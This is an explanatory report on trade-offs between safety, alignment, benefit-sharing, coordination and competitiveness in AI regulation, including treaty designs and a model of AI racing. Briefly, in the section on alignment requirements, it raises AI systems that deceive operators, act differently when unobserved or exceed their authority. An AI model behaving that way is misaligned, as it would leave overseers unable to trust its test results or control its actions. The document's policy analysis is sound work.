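# Conflicts between safety, benefit-sharing and competitiveness goals in AI regulation

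## The goals, and what it means for them to conflict

AI regulation means the laws, contract terms and international agreements that set conditions on how companies build, release and sell artificial intelligence systems. Much of the recent argument concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, and frontier states, the countries that host those companies (currently mainly the United States and China). People want regulation to make catastrophe less likely, keep AI systems doing what their makers and users intend, give poorer countries a fair share of the gains, and get states to act together. Most governments with an AI industry also want that industry to stay ahead. Whether one programme can achieve all these goals depends on which kinds of obstacles it faces.

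### Five goals and who presses them

Catastrophic risk is the chance that an AI system causes or enables harm on the scale of mass deaths, or escapes human control. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three members of the US House of Representatives, would address this risk by letting the Commerce Secretary block the release of a model that seems unacceptably dangerous. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, rate it the strongest of three serious bills, though most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Safety researchers and advocacy groups press for this kind of power. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute calls voluntary frameworks "not enough" without a power to block releases (TAG24, *Trump gives government access to powerful AI models with new executive order*). Some developers now ask for limits too. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman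 of OpenAI want AI companies to agree on how far superintelligence may go, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

An alignment requirement is a legal or contractual duty to show that an AI system pursues the goals its developers and users intend and stays within its authorised scope. A developer might, for instance, have to give a regulator test results in which a coding agent never touches a computer outside its assigned task. The SAFE draft comes at the same aim from the other end, by making developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Much the same people press for alignment rules as for catastrophe rules, but the goals differ. A system that faithfully serves its user is still dangerous if the user wants a pathogen. And a shutdown switch limits the damage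 from a misaligned system without showing that any system is aligned. (The AI Kill Switch Act, one of two bills that Benedetto and Lewis (2026), in *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws*, describe, would oblige certain developers to keep such a switch.)

International coordination means states agreeing on shared rules or procedures and keeping to them. A modest example is the incident-reporting hotline between the United States and China. Dario Amodei, who runs the developer Anthropic, welcomes the White House's steps towards it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants more safety coordination with China, with the United States keeping its export controls (government restrictions on selling chips, models or know-how abroad) while it negotiates.

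Competitiveness is the ability of a firm or country to gain or keep a lead in AI capability, market share or investment. A rule can serve this goal by limiting other rules. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order inviting developers to give the government up to 30 days' early access to models with advanced cyber capabilities. Gold (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models* that, under one clause of the order, nothing in the scheme authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. Frontier states push hardest for competitiveness. Trump later set up a unit to coordinate federal work so that America keeps leading the world in superintelligence, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

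Benefit sharing, finally, covers deliberate efforts to give other countries access to AI's economic and social gains. A simple rule would require developers to charge less where incomes are lower. In January 2025, ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month everywhere. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) estimates that a year's subscription cost at least a fifth of average annual income per person in low-income countries. Low- and middle-income countries have the most to gain from sharing, and the United Nations' AI Advisory Body has argued for it on grounds of development and self-determination. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2025) warns that AI development on its current course could exclude billions of people from its benefits.

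### Three channels for sharing the benefits

Some of the gains reach other countries anyway, because companies want customers there. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) distinguishes this passive spread through markets from deliberate sharing. Dennis and colleagues classify deliberate sharing by what is shared.

Governments and companies can share development resources: chips, data, trained people and knowledge of training methods. States could jointly fund computing power, as European states did for particle physics at CERN, or pay the cloud bills of developers in poorer countries. This form of sharing suits a government that wants its own AI industry.

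Access to finished systems is cheaper to provide. Ways to provide it include regional pricing, export finance and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Export finance has been small in scale so far. The US Export-Import Bank authorised nearly $8 million for foreign purchases of American AI technology between January 2020 and September 2023.

The remaining channel is to share financial proceeds. A developer might sign a windfall clause, which commits it in advance to give away a large share of any extremely large profits. Governments might also pay into a global fund. Recipients can spend the money on whatever they need most, but it gives them no say over the technology. A country that fears dependence on foreign AI may want that say more than the money.

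These differences matter because "benefit sharing" can satisfy one supporter and disappoint another. Dennis and colleagues point out that a frontier state may share access precisely to win market share and allies, and that the resulting dependence is a success for that state but a failure for a recipient seeking self-determination. Frontier states can also use sharing to coordinate on safety through conditional access, giving chips, models or money only to countries that accept stated safety duties. Each channel also has practical difficulties that affect how a programme could combine them.

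### Three kinds of conflict

Suppose a frontier state ships advanced chips to a country that has few. Local developers can then train models in local languages, but they, or anyone who breaks into the data centre, can also train dangerous ones. This is a direct conflict, because the same rule advances one goal and sets back another. The conflict would remain even with more money or if every state adopted the rule. Policymakers would have to redesign the rule, for example by lending monitored cloud access instead of shipping hardware, or accept the loss.

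A budget conflict arises when goals compete for the same money, chips, staff or negotiating time. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring work, with more than 100 still to follow, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Safety work doesn't make a product worse, but those staff can't spend the same hours on the next one. Dennis and colleagues note that moving computing power away from the leading developers could slow frontier development and so delay discoveries that the recipients would have used. Legislators also have limited votes and concessions to bargain with. In September 2026, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* described a Senate draft that combined a duty of care and a power to block models with an override of state AI laws, which looks a lot like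 a trade.

In a rivalry conflict, a rule puts a company at a disadvantage only because its competitors do not follow the same rule. A company that tests for three months loses customers to one that tests for three days, and would lose far fewer if both tested for three months. The remedy is a common rule, a limit that binds every competitor at once. Anthropic's plans fit this pattern. Amodei wants the law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days before anyone uses a more capable model to improve future models, while InfoCom reports that Anthropic plans a 14-day trial for itself. Anthropic may have other reasons for starting with a shorter period, but the gap is what one would expect from a company that is willing to wait longer mainly if its competitors do too.

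Two questions usually distinguish the kinds of conflict. The first is whether the loss would disappear if every developer in every country obeyed the rule. If it would, rivalry caused it. If not, the second question is whether more money or more trained staff would remove the loss. If they would, it is a budget conflict, and otherwise it is a direct one.

Actual disputes tend to mix them. An early draft of Trump's June order had a 90-day window, and companies pushed for 14 days before the administration settled on 30. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, reportedly warned him that the measure would hurt the United States in its race with China, which is a claim about rivalry. Industry sources also told Gold that models develop so fast that 90 days is a long time. That objection would partly apply even under a worldwide rule, since customers everywhere would still be using older systems.

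### A six-month test before release

A hypothetical rule shows how the kinds of conflict differ. Country A requires six months of government testing before any frontier model goes on sale, and the government may block a model that fails. The testing period is about six times as long as the window in the June 2026 order and, unlike that window, is mandatory. Country A's leading developer finishes a model on 1 January. A rival in Country B finishes an equally capable model four months later, on 1 May. Users in Country C, a low-income country, get an affordable version a year after the first sale anywhere.

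| | No test | Only A tests | A and B both test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's model goes on sale | 1 January | 1 July | 1 July |
| B's model goes on sale | 1 May | 1 May | 1 November |
| A's position | 4 months ahead | 2 months behind | 4 months ahead |
| First such model on any market | 1 January, untested | 1 May, untested | 1 July, tested |
| Affordable version reaches C | 1 January, next year | 1 May, next year | 1 July, next year |

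If A acts alone, its developer loses six months of sales and its lead. A gains little in return, because the first model on the market is still untested and arrives only four months later, from another country. A does benefit somewhat if its testers have by then found software holes that defenders can patch. If both countries adopt the rule, A's four-month lead comes back and nobody sells an untested model, so the loss of the lead was a rivalry conflict.

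Under the common rule, the extra wait in Country C grows from four months to six, because B's early release no longer shortens it. If the model would have helped clinics there diagnose tuberculosis, patients face that delay however many countries sign. Safety and benefit-sharing conflict directly here, because a programme that counts benefits has to weigh the delay against the harm that testing prevents.

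Who may use the model during the test also matters. Under the June order, developers work with the government to choose "trusted partners" for early access, and Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* notes that the order gives no criteria for the choice. If A did the same in the invented case, its own banks and hospitals might start using the model in January while C's waited eighteen months. Reserving some early places for C would reduce the conflict but carry some risk of leaks.

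Six months gives evaluators time to test alignment by watching the model work through long tasks and checking whether it stays within its instructions. A pass is evidence about the situations they tried, weaker evidence about others, and no evidence about what the developer does with the model in-house before the sale. The SAFE draft would therefore require testing before internal use too, which would slow development more. If the test applies only to sales, the developer can train the successor in the meantime, so its models keep arriving at the old rate, half a year late. If staff can't use the new model to help build its successor during the test, each generation delays the next.

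A common rule creates problems of its own. Twice as many models need testing, and if skilled evaluators are scarce the queue lengthens, which is a budget conflict. A and B must each be able to check that the other is testing. A third country trying to catch up faces the same six months with a smaller company and less cash, and may see the rule as a way to preserve the current order. Dennis and colleagues expect that states with less advanced AI sectors may stay out of agreements they think will hold back their own industries. The table also assumes that B keeps to its schedule, but a rival that sees a chance to overtake may hurry or cut corners. Models of racing are meant to capture this response.

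### The view that the goals support one another

Shortly before the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Daniel Privitera, who directs the KIRA Center for AI risks, argued in *Time* against the "trilemma" in which a society must give up progress, safety or democratic participation. They thought the choice was mostly false and that believing in it was itself harmful, because people who wrongly imagine that others reject their values harden their own rhetoric, which turns a perceived split into a real one.

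Their case rests on four policies. First, governments would invest in useful applications of existing AI and make large developers responsible for the safety of the underlying models, so that a three-person start-up building on them would not be. Second, governments would fund research on trustworthy AI, which regulators would also use to determine which models are too dangerous to open-source. Third, they would put oversight under democratic control, including a minimal set of binding global rules. Fourth, they would track who holds the chips needed for large training runs, possibly license the laboratories allowed to train the next generation of models, and require testing of new models by outside experts.

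The start-up example is good because it shows a safety duty that reduces the burden on the firms spreading the benefits. But Bengio and Privitera concede more than their conclusion suggests, since they accept that restricting open-source release concentrates power as well as lowering the risk of misuse. They propose democratising oversight of dangerous technology while keeping direct access to it restricted. That may be enough for a citizen worried about unelected executives, but it would give a government that wanted chips only a vote. They also use "progress" to mean cures and productivity, whoever achieves them. National competitiveness is not among their three values, so they largely leave the rivalry conflict unaddressed, apart from calling for worldwide rules.

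Later versions of the argument do address competition. OpenAI's Chris Lehane responded to the June 2026 order by saying that safety and innovation must advance "hand-in-hand" to keep America's lead. Amodei's "Race to the Top" describes a mechanism: recruits tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, and those companies then take an interest in it. Amodei admits that this works best for a company at the front of the field, and that being at the front speeds up the whole field. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic draws others into both the safety race and the race to develop AI, which is a bad tradeoff if its best safety practice is still inadequate. Amodei reports the recruiting effect from his own experience, and nobody has measured it against the acceleration.

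### What different kinds of evidence can show

A design proposal can show that a set of rules is consistent on paper and which body would enforce each rule, but not that states would sign. With formal models, researchers can prove that a conflict follows from stated assumptions, such as how much a lead is worth, but not that the real contest resembles those assumptions. Laboratory games let researchers change one condition and observe the effect on behaviour, though volunteers playing for small sums may behave differently from heads of government. Surveys record what people say they would accept, but respondents usually don't have to live with the consequences of their answers.

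Precedents from other technologies show that states have made and kept a particular bargain before. How well they apply to AI depends on how the technologies differ. For example, a model's weights are much easier to copy than a reactor. Enacted laws show which compromises legislators could pass, but many are too new to have visible effects. New York's frontier law takes effect in January 2027 and Illinois's yearly audits begin in 2028, according to Tam, in *United States*. Researchers can sometimes trace who received controlled chips and models, but they have to estimate what the excluded countries would have built without the controls.

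A company's conduct is useful evidence of its priorities when it involves a sacrifice. Anthropic says it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, which is better evidence than a pledge that it will make sacrifices for safety, but is still one firm's account of its own motives. Diplomatic agreements show what governments are willing to endorse, which may be very little. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) finds that many initiatives rest on voluntary commitments or broadly defined principles, which a state can sign without giving anything up. All of these sources share a gap on catastrophic risk, because nobody can count the disasters that a rule prevented. Evidence about the burdens of safety rules will therefore tend to be firmer than evidence about their benefits, so a simple tally of the two would be biased against the rules.

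## Proposals for a combined regulatory programme

No group of states has run a programme that pursues all five goals at once. Researchers have published several designs, and writing one means deciding things that a list of goals leaves open, such as who loses access when a member breaks a safety rule. Because none of these designs has been tested, the case for each rests on reasoning and on comparisons with older treaties.

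### The main designs

In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024), a former OpenAI employee, proposes a club of states that would regulate frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes, share the benefits of safe systems (especially with states that would otherwise get little), and help stop nonmembers from undercutting the club. The United States and its democratic allies would form the core. They contribute more than 90 percent of the value of the chip supply chain, so they could cut off chips to a state that refuses the rules. O'Keefe borrows loosely from the nuclear bargain, in which states accept controls in return for help with peaceful uses. Shared benefits would compensate members for the cost of regulation, and export controls would keep outsiders from gaining by avoiding it.

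The framework that Adan and colleagues published at Oxford in December 2025 starts from the countries that AI may leave out. It has three pillars: redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer with training, and non-proliferation, which means keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading. It also covers what a recipient country needs before it can use what it receives. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) adds practical mechanisms for the Global Majority, which is roughly Africa, Asia and Latin America. One is a public AI infrastructure modelled on India's digital payment system, which would offer shared datasets and small, efficient models. Another is a patent pool like those that helped spread life-saving medicines.

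The same brief proposes that states commit to open-weight models, which is in tension with non-proliferation because nobody can recall a model once others have downloaded it. The conflict may be slight for the modest baseline models the brief describes, as long as someone checks which models are modest.

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), written for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, proposes a treaty under which states first agree on objectives and procedures, then negotiate separate protocols on particular problems. It calls for an early safety protocol because the possible harm is very large and could come soon. NYU CIC's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes a similar structure, a single framework with annexes that governments can negotiate and implement.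 Separate protocols let states act on safety while they still disagree about money, but they also let a frontier state sign the safety protocol and never sign the one on benefits, which O'Keefe's package is meant to prevent.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four possible institutions instead of a single treaty. A scientific commission would build agreement about opportunities and risks, much as the UN's climate panel does. A governance organisation would set safety standards and perhaps monitor compliance. A "Frontier AI Collaborative" would buy or build advanced systems and distribute them to countries the market serves badly, and a safety project would give leading researchers the computing power and model access they need. The paper gives as much attention to the problems with these institutions as to the proposals themselves.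 Ho and colleagues doubt, for instance, that the Collaborative would promote development effectively, because poor countries face much more basic obstacles than a lack of access to models.

### Assembling the parts

A regulator would start with a capability threshold to determine which systems the other rules cover. O'Keefe would have member states monitor the largest users of cloud computing to find likely frontier developers, then test their models for specific dangerous abilities. Models without those abilities would fall outside the agreement. Cass-Beggs and colleagues sketch four tiers of risk. Systems of negligible risk face no international rules, and systems of manageable risk need a national licence that meets common standards. Riskier but still tolerable systems may exist only inside an international joint laboratory, and nobody may develop systems of unacceptable risk until adequate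 controls exist.

Thresholds avoid a lot of conflict because the safety rules never apply to products like an app that identifies crop diseases, but they are hard to keep at the right level. Ho and colleagues point out that models that were at the frontier a year earlier are already outdated and widely available. A law that covers only "the most capable models" stops covering old ones even if they are still dangerous. If the law instead covers a fixed list of abilities, it will apply to more and more ordinary products as the technology improves.

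The joint laboratory addresses the rivalry conflict, because companies and countries can't race to build something that only one shared institution may build. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) goes further, proposing a single international laboratory backed by a global moratorium. Member states would share its scientific breakthroughs and economic gains, and the proposal assumes they would have good reason to join even without access to its internal research. In both versions, the leading companies would lose the products they presumably expect to be most profitable. It's hard to see why a frontier state would agree unless it already thought the danger was serious.

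Below that level, developers would need a licence. Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest making it conditional on outside safety evaluations and on security good enough to keep determined hackers from stealing the model's weights. A regulator could also ask for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. If a developer claims that a model can't help a novice make a pathogen, the safety case would break this into smaller claims (the model lacks some of the knowledge, filters catch requests for the rest, users can't remove the filters) and give evidence for each. Outside auditors would then try to defeat the filters. This format exposes the weakest claim but doesn't set a minimum standard for it.

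States then have to check one another's compliance. O'Keefe thinks they won't let an international body regulate their AI companies directly, so a central organisation would publish standards and each member would write them into its own law. To enforce compliance, the organisation's experts would inspect members, members would review one another, and the most powerful states would use their intelligence and diplomatic pressure. Ho and colleagues rank the options by intrusiveness. States could simply report on themselves, as under the Paris climate agreement. An international body could review their regulations, as the Financial Action Task Force does for money laundering, or it could find and inspect large data centres. More intrusive checks catch more violations, but they are harder to agree on, partly because governments fear that inspectors will pass secrets to their adversaries. Chips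 that report or limit their own use might one day reduce that fear, but O'Keefe notes that nobody yet knows how well they would withstand a well-resourced attacker.

Benefit sharing needs its own institutions. Dennis and colleagues propose opening a shared pool of computing power to users who meet agreed criteria. Besides the global fund mentioned earlier, money could come from larger foreign aid budgets, or a public body could buy shares in AI companies and pay out the dividends internationally. That body's income would rise with the companies' success, and so presumably with the disruption they cause, making it a kind of insurance. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes development funds set up through the United Nations, the World Bank and regional development banks. UNCTAD (2025), the UN's trade and development body, suggests a hub for training and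 technology transfer. Recipients may need several of these together, because computing power is little use without engineers or a reliable electricity supply.

Some safety proposals barely address benefit-sharing. The draft treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) covers it in a single sentence, in which states promise to collaborate in good faith on "effective measures". That promise would offer very little to a government that had just given up the right to train large models.

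### Conditional access

Under conditional access, a state that stops meeting its safety duties loses its share of the benefits. This addresses a collective action problem that Dennis and colleagues describe, in which every state gains if all follow common standards, but each may do better still by ignoring them.

People support benefit-sharing for different reasons, most of them unrelated to safety rules. Dennis and colleagues sort these motives into three groups. Some supporters want economic growth in poorer countries and support for workers whose jobs AI automates. Others want countries to be able to develop and regulate technology according to their own values. The remaining motives are geopolitical: getting more states to accept safety standards, making it less damaging to lose a race, improving collective security, and gaining partners. As a precedent for collective security, they mention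 that the United States shares satellite-tracking data even with China, because a collision in orbit would harm both.

Only the geopolitical group clearly calls for conditions. A donor who wants to reduce poverty might well prefer to send the money regardless of a country's AI laws. Conditions therefore help coordination but partly undermine the other aims, because a poor country that fails to pass a safety law gets less help.

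Access is also a much weaker incentive for the United States and China, which already have frontier models, than for countries that lack them and may want them badly. For states like these two, Ho and colleagues suggest that members could refuse to import AI from any country without certification, much as they bar flights from countries whose aviation rules don't meet international standards. That would threaten the exporters' sales, though a frontier state with a large home market might accept the loss. Without such a measure, conditional access mostly constrains the countries least able to build a catastrophic system in the near future.

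### What an alignment requirement would ask a developer to prove

An alignment requirement has to turn "the system does what it should" into claims that an auditor can check. A workable version might require four things of the developer. First, it would write down what the system may do and whose permission the system needs for anything else. Second, it would show that the system stays within those limits on long and difficult tasks, including when the system meets an obstacle or someone tries to trick it. Third, it would show that the system behaves the same way when it doesn't appear to be under observation. Fourth, it would show that staff would notice a breach and could stop it. This last claim is about containment rather than alignment, but regulators would want it in case the other evidence is wrong.

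The methods behind that evidence have a known weakness. O'Keefe explains that developers align models by judging whether their behaviour is desirable. People can rate a paragraph of text, and a developer can train a model on those ratings or on written principles. People find more complicated behaviour harder to judge, so the training signal gets worse. Cass-Beggs and colleagues write that no technique reliably aligns an AI system even with common-sense values. They add that a system with badly specified goals might deceive its operators, in which case good behaviour during a test would be poor evidence of good behaviour later. Both publications date from 2024, and methods may have improved since.

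Testing has statistical limits that don't change over time. Suppose evaluators give an agent 3,000 independent tasks and it never exceeds its authority. With no failures in *n* trials, the failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n* (at 95 percent confidence), which here is one in 1,000. If customers then run the agent a million times a day, there could be up to about 1,000 breaches a day. This also assumes that real tasks resemble the test tasks, which is optimistic.

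Cass-Beggs and colleagues cite a stricter standard, from nuclear power, as one example of how other industries set tolerable risks. The chance of severe core damage at a nuclear plant must typically be below one in 10,000 per year. If any single breach by an AI agent could be catastrophic, an agent that performs a million tasks a day, or 365 million a year, would need a failure rate of about one in 3.65 trillion tasks to meet that standard. Evaluators would need about 11 trillion trials without a breach to show it. Most breaches would be harmless, so the real requirement is much looser, but testing alone will not come close to proving that very rare, very severe failures are absent.

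Evaluators might learn more by looking inside the model, but this conflicts with security. Ho and colleagues note that outsiders can develop evaluations and attempt attacks through an ordinary remote connection, but need the weights to study a model's internal workings. Each outside team that holds the weights adds another place where someone could steal them. Ho and colleagues think some of the work on internal workings could use older, less sensitive models. That helps researchers more than auditors, who have to approve the new model.

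If the law requires proof that a model is aligned in the ordinary sense of the word, probably no frontier model will pass, and the requirement will in effect be a ban. If the law requires only clean test results, regulators will approve some systems with rare failures that nobody has seen. A more sensible rule would tie a model's permitted uses to the evidence for its safety. For example, a model that has completed 3,000 test tasks without failure might be allowed to draft code for a person to check, but not to run a power grid. This rule would also slow the spread of the most profitable uses, in both rich and poor countries.

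### How the designs compare

The designers rarely say outright which goal should give way when two conflict, so the last row of the table lists the goal inferred from what each design restricts.

| | O'Keefe | Adan and colleagues | Cass-Beggs and colleagues | Ho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who joins | The United States and democratic allies at the core, then most states that accept the package; China's place stays open | Global Majority states, together with those that hold the technology | A core group first, eventually every state | Broad membership for the science body; perhaps a smaller club for standards |
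| What a member gives | Safety law and export controls; the largest winners also contribute benefits | Holders share gains and technology; recipients meet safety conditions | Enforcement of common standards at home and cooperation with verification | Adoption of standards, possibly with inspections |
| What a member gets | Access to frontier chips and models, plus a choice of aid for states that need it | Money, technology and training | Protection from other states' dangerous systems, and benefits under other protocols | Help with regulation, and possibly models from the Collaborative |
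| What happens to violators | Expulsion and loss of frontier hardware and software | Presumably less access, since sharing depends on safety | The designers leave enforcement for later work | Possible loss of models or computing power; import limits |
| Which goal yields | Benefit sharing, where a recipient could leave and keep dangerous assets | Access, where capabilities are dangerous; elsewhere, some of the owners' exclusive control | National competitiveness, in the two riskiest tiers | No fixed ranking |

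O'Keefe's design is the most favourable to competitiveness, at least for the founding members, whose lead in chips gives the club its power. It therefore seems the design a frontier state would be most likely to propose, and probably the one China would be least likely to accept, since China is trying to build a chip industry that wouldn't depend on the club. Cass-Beggs and colleagues ask more of frontier states but give less detail on how to enforce compliance.

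### A middle-income state considers an offer

Country D is an invented middle-income state with good universities, a few data centres and no frontier developer. A club of richer states offers it subsidised access to an advanced model. The supplier runs the model on its own computers, monitors use for signs of danger, and can switch the service off. In return, D passes a safety law requiring anyone who trains a model above the club's threshold to have a licence and an outside audit. D also keeps a register of advanced chips, reports every resale, and admits inspectors to its larger data centres.

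Suppose the access is worth $500 million a year to D and compliance costs $100 million, so membership is worth $400 million. If another supplier offers a weaker model with no conditions, worth $300 million, D would still join the club. It would not join if inspections and paperwork pushed the cost of compliance above $200 million. O'Keefe expects this kind of competition and warns that China may make offers with fewer conditions than the club's.

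The club then considers adding computing power, which would be worth $200 million a year under its rules. It could rent the power to D through the cloud or ship the chips. Outside the rules, shipped chips would be worth $350 million because D could use them in ways the club forbids.

| Club's offer | Yearly value to D if it stays | If it leaves | Advantage of staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access only | $400 million | $300 million | $100 million |
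| Model access and cloud computing | $600 million | $300 million | $300 million |
| Model access and shipped chips | $600 million | $650 million | −$50 million |

If the chips are shipped to D, it does better by leaving once they arrive. O'Keefe worries that a state might defect in this way and "still walk away with shared assets", and wants benefits that empower recipients but are robust to defection. Cloud access is much better at withstanding defection than at empowering recipients. D gets the same computing power, but its researchers use it on terms that someone else sets and can change.

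The chip register also has limits. Inspectors can use it to find out where a chip is, but not what it is computing, and it does not cover computers that D's citizens rent abroad. It would still make a large training run inside D harder to hide, which is probably the club's main reason for wanting it.

D's own AI companies may like the deal less than its hospitals do, because they now compete with a subsidised foreign model, even though the threshold exempts them from most of the safety law. The monitoring that reassures the supplier could also expose medical records or government business unless the contract limits what the supplier can see and keep.

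### Difficulties with sharing, and the replies

Dennis and colleagues set out five difficulties that apply to every form of benefit sharing. One is that it may be redundant, because markets will spread AI anyway. By early 2025, people in more than 150 countries had downloaded open-weight models such as Meta's Llama 2 hundreds of millions of times, and the price of using leading models was falling. But Dennis and colleagues calculate that moderate use of one leading model then cost about $18 a month, which was 9 percent of monthly GDP per person in India and 17 percent in Ethiopia. This objection to relying on markets weakens as prices fall. A programme with strict safety rules has a stronger reason to share benefits deliberately, because markets won't deliver a capability that the rules keep off the market, and the need for sharing grows as the programme restricts more.

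Sharing may also be intractable, since many governments and companies would have to do expensive things that run against their interests. Foreign aid is a discouraging precedent, as only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN target of 0.7 percent of national income in 2023. Dennis and colleagues would begin with useful, low-risk projects, such as internet infrastructure and narrow applications for health or farming, to build trust for larger bargains. Cass-Beggs and colleagues add that states and companies will more readily promise to redistribute gains before anyone has made them, which is also the idea behind the windfall clause. This is a reasonable argument for seeking commitments early, but signatories may easily break them when the money arrives.

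The most serious safety objection is the added risk. Wider access gives more people the chance to misuse a system, and more competitors at the frontier may mean more pressure to skip tests. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adds that it may be harder to coordinate states on the responsible use of computing power if many more of them have large amounts of it. Dennis and colleagues reply that suppliers can control how they share. Cloud companies could classify what customers are running and look for dangerous training runs, and developers could offer models through remote connections that limit modification. They admit that controls built into chips need a lot more research. These replies are fairly convincing for rented services, which a supplier can stop, but they do little to address the risk from weights or hardware that someone else already holds.

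Geopolitical limits are harder to design around. Frontier states already restrict chip exports, and Dennis and colleagues expect sharing to be most contentious when AI is most strategically important. Suppliers could leave out the capabilities most relevant to national security, but a general-purpose model doesn't divide neatly into civilian and military parts, and what remains might not be worth much. Another reply is that sharing can serve the frontier state's own interests by winning markets and allies. Where that is true, sharing will probably happen, but it will go to the countries most useful as allies, which may not be those with the greatest need.

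The remaining difficulty is coercion. A frontier state could impose new controls on technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then offer to relax them in exchange for concessions. Or it could wait until a country's public services rely on its models, then threaten to withdraw them. Dennis and colleagues reply that recipients should help design the arrangements and that suppliers should give credible assurances. Their point about representation is sound, since of seven recent international AI initiatives outside the UN, the G7 countries had joined all and 118 countries had joined none.

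### The charge of dependence

Critics of conditional access also argue that it makes poorer states dependent even if nobody intends to coerce them. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) describes a systemic dependency in which countries adopt systems designed for very different societies while Western companies dominate their markets, often at the expense of local innovation. Safety conditions could deepen this dependency. Dennis and colleagues mention contracts that might forbid a recipient to develop competing models or require it to use the provider's cloud, and they accept that even well-intentioned monitoring could undermine the self-determination that sharing is meant to promote.

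Country D shows why this is hard to fix. Its $300 million advantage from staying in the club with cloud access keeps it complying with the safety rules, but the club can also threaten to take that advantage away in a dispute over fishing rights or a UN vote. As D's hospitals rebuild their work around the model, D would lose more by leaving, so the threat grows.

O'Keefe would let recipient states lead when members decide what to share, and would let each choose from a menu that includes cash and help with building domestic capacity. That gives them influence at the start, but less once they depend on the service. For that later period, T7's *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), written by think tanks that advise the G7, recommends binding access rights, continuity clauses and jointly governed infrastructure. It describes access as fragile and reversible because a few providers can withdraw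 it.

A continuity clause that always held would remove both the threat of blackmail and the penalty for breaking the safety rules. A programme could try to remove the threat but keep the penalty by listing the breaches that justify suspension, having a neutral panel decide whether one has occurred, and requiring a year's notice. (Cass-Beggs and colleagues include a body to settle disputes.) It could also let the supplier withhold newer models from a violator but not switch off the model the violator's clinics already use. D would then have much less to fear from a dispute over fish, but also less reason to obey the safety law, especially if the model it already had was good enough for most purposes.

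## Game theory of racing and of sharing the winnings

Whether a developer or a state keeps a bargain depends partly on what it expects its rivals to do. Game theorists study this by listing each player's choices, assigning payoffs to every combination, and looking for an equilibrium, a set of choices that no player would change alone. They have used this method to study how much safety competitors give up to win an AI race, and whether a promise to share the prize would make them give up less.

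### How a lead turns into safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so taking more precautions slows a team down. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, which gives everyone 0. If the system works, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams, from 0 (a team doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster).

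Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by Δ = 0.2, and e = 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, its rival can win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.4. That would give the rival a payoff of almost 0.4, which is better than the 0.3 it expects from losing (half of 0.6). The leader therefore has to cut its safety too. Once the leader is down to 0.4, the rival would have to go to 0.2 to win, and it gets 0.2 whether it wins or loses, so it has no reason to try. In general the rival stops trying when s − Δ = (1 − e)s, which makes the leader's safety Δ/e, or 1 if the lead is at least as large as e. Here the leader wins with a 60 percent chance of disaster, even though the rival never takes the risk itself. (The percentage follows from the invented inputs and isn't an estimate of any real danger.)

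Adding rivals usually makes the race more dangerous, because the leader tends to have a smaller lead when there are more teams. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and μ, where a large μ means that capability matters more than cutting corners. The average gap between the best two of n teams is then μ/(n + 1), so it halves when the number of teams rises from two to five. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calibrates a different model and also finds that each lab races harder when there are more labs.

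More surprisingly, teams that know more tend to be less safe. With e = 1 and μ = 2, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows nothing about any team's capability has to choose one level of safety for all situations. When capabilities are public, a leader with a close rival cuts its safety sharply, and a leader that is far ahead can't offset this by going above full safety. Both patterns have exceptions. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks, but a weak team seldom wins in a large field, so adding teams can reduce the danger. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the chance of disaster is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five.

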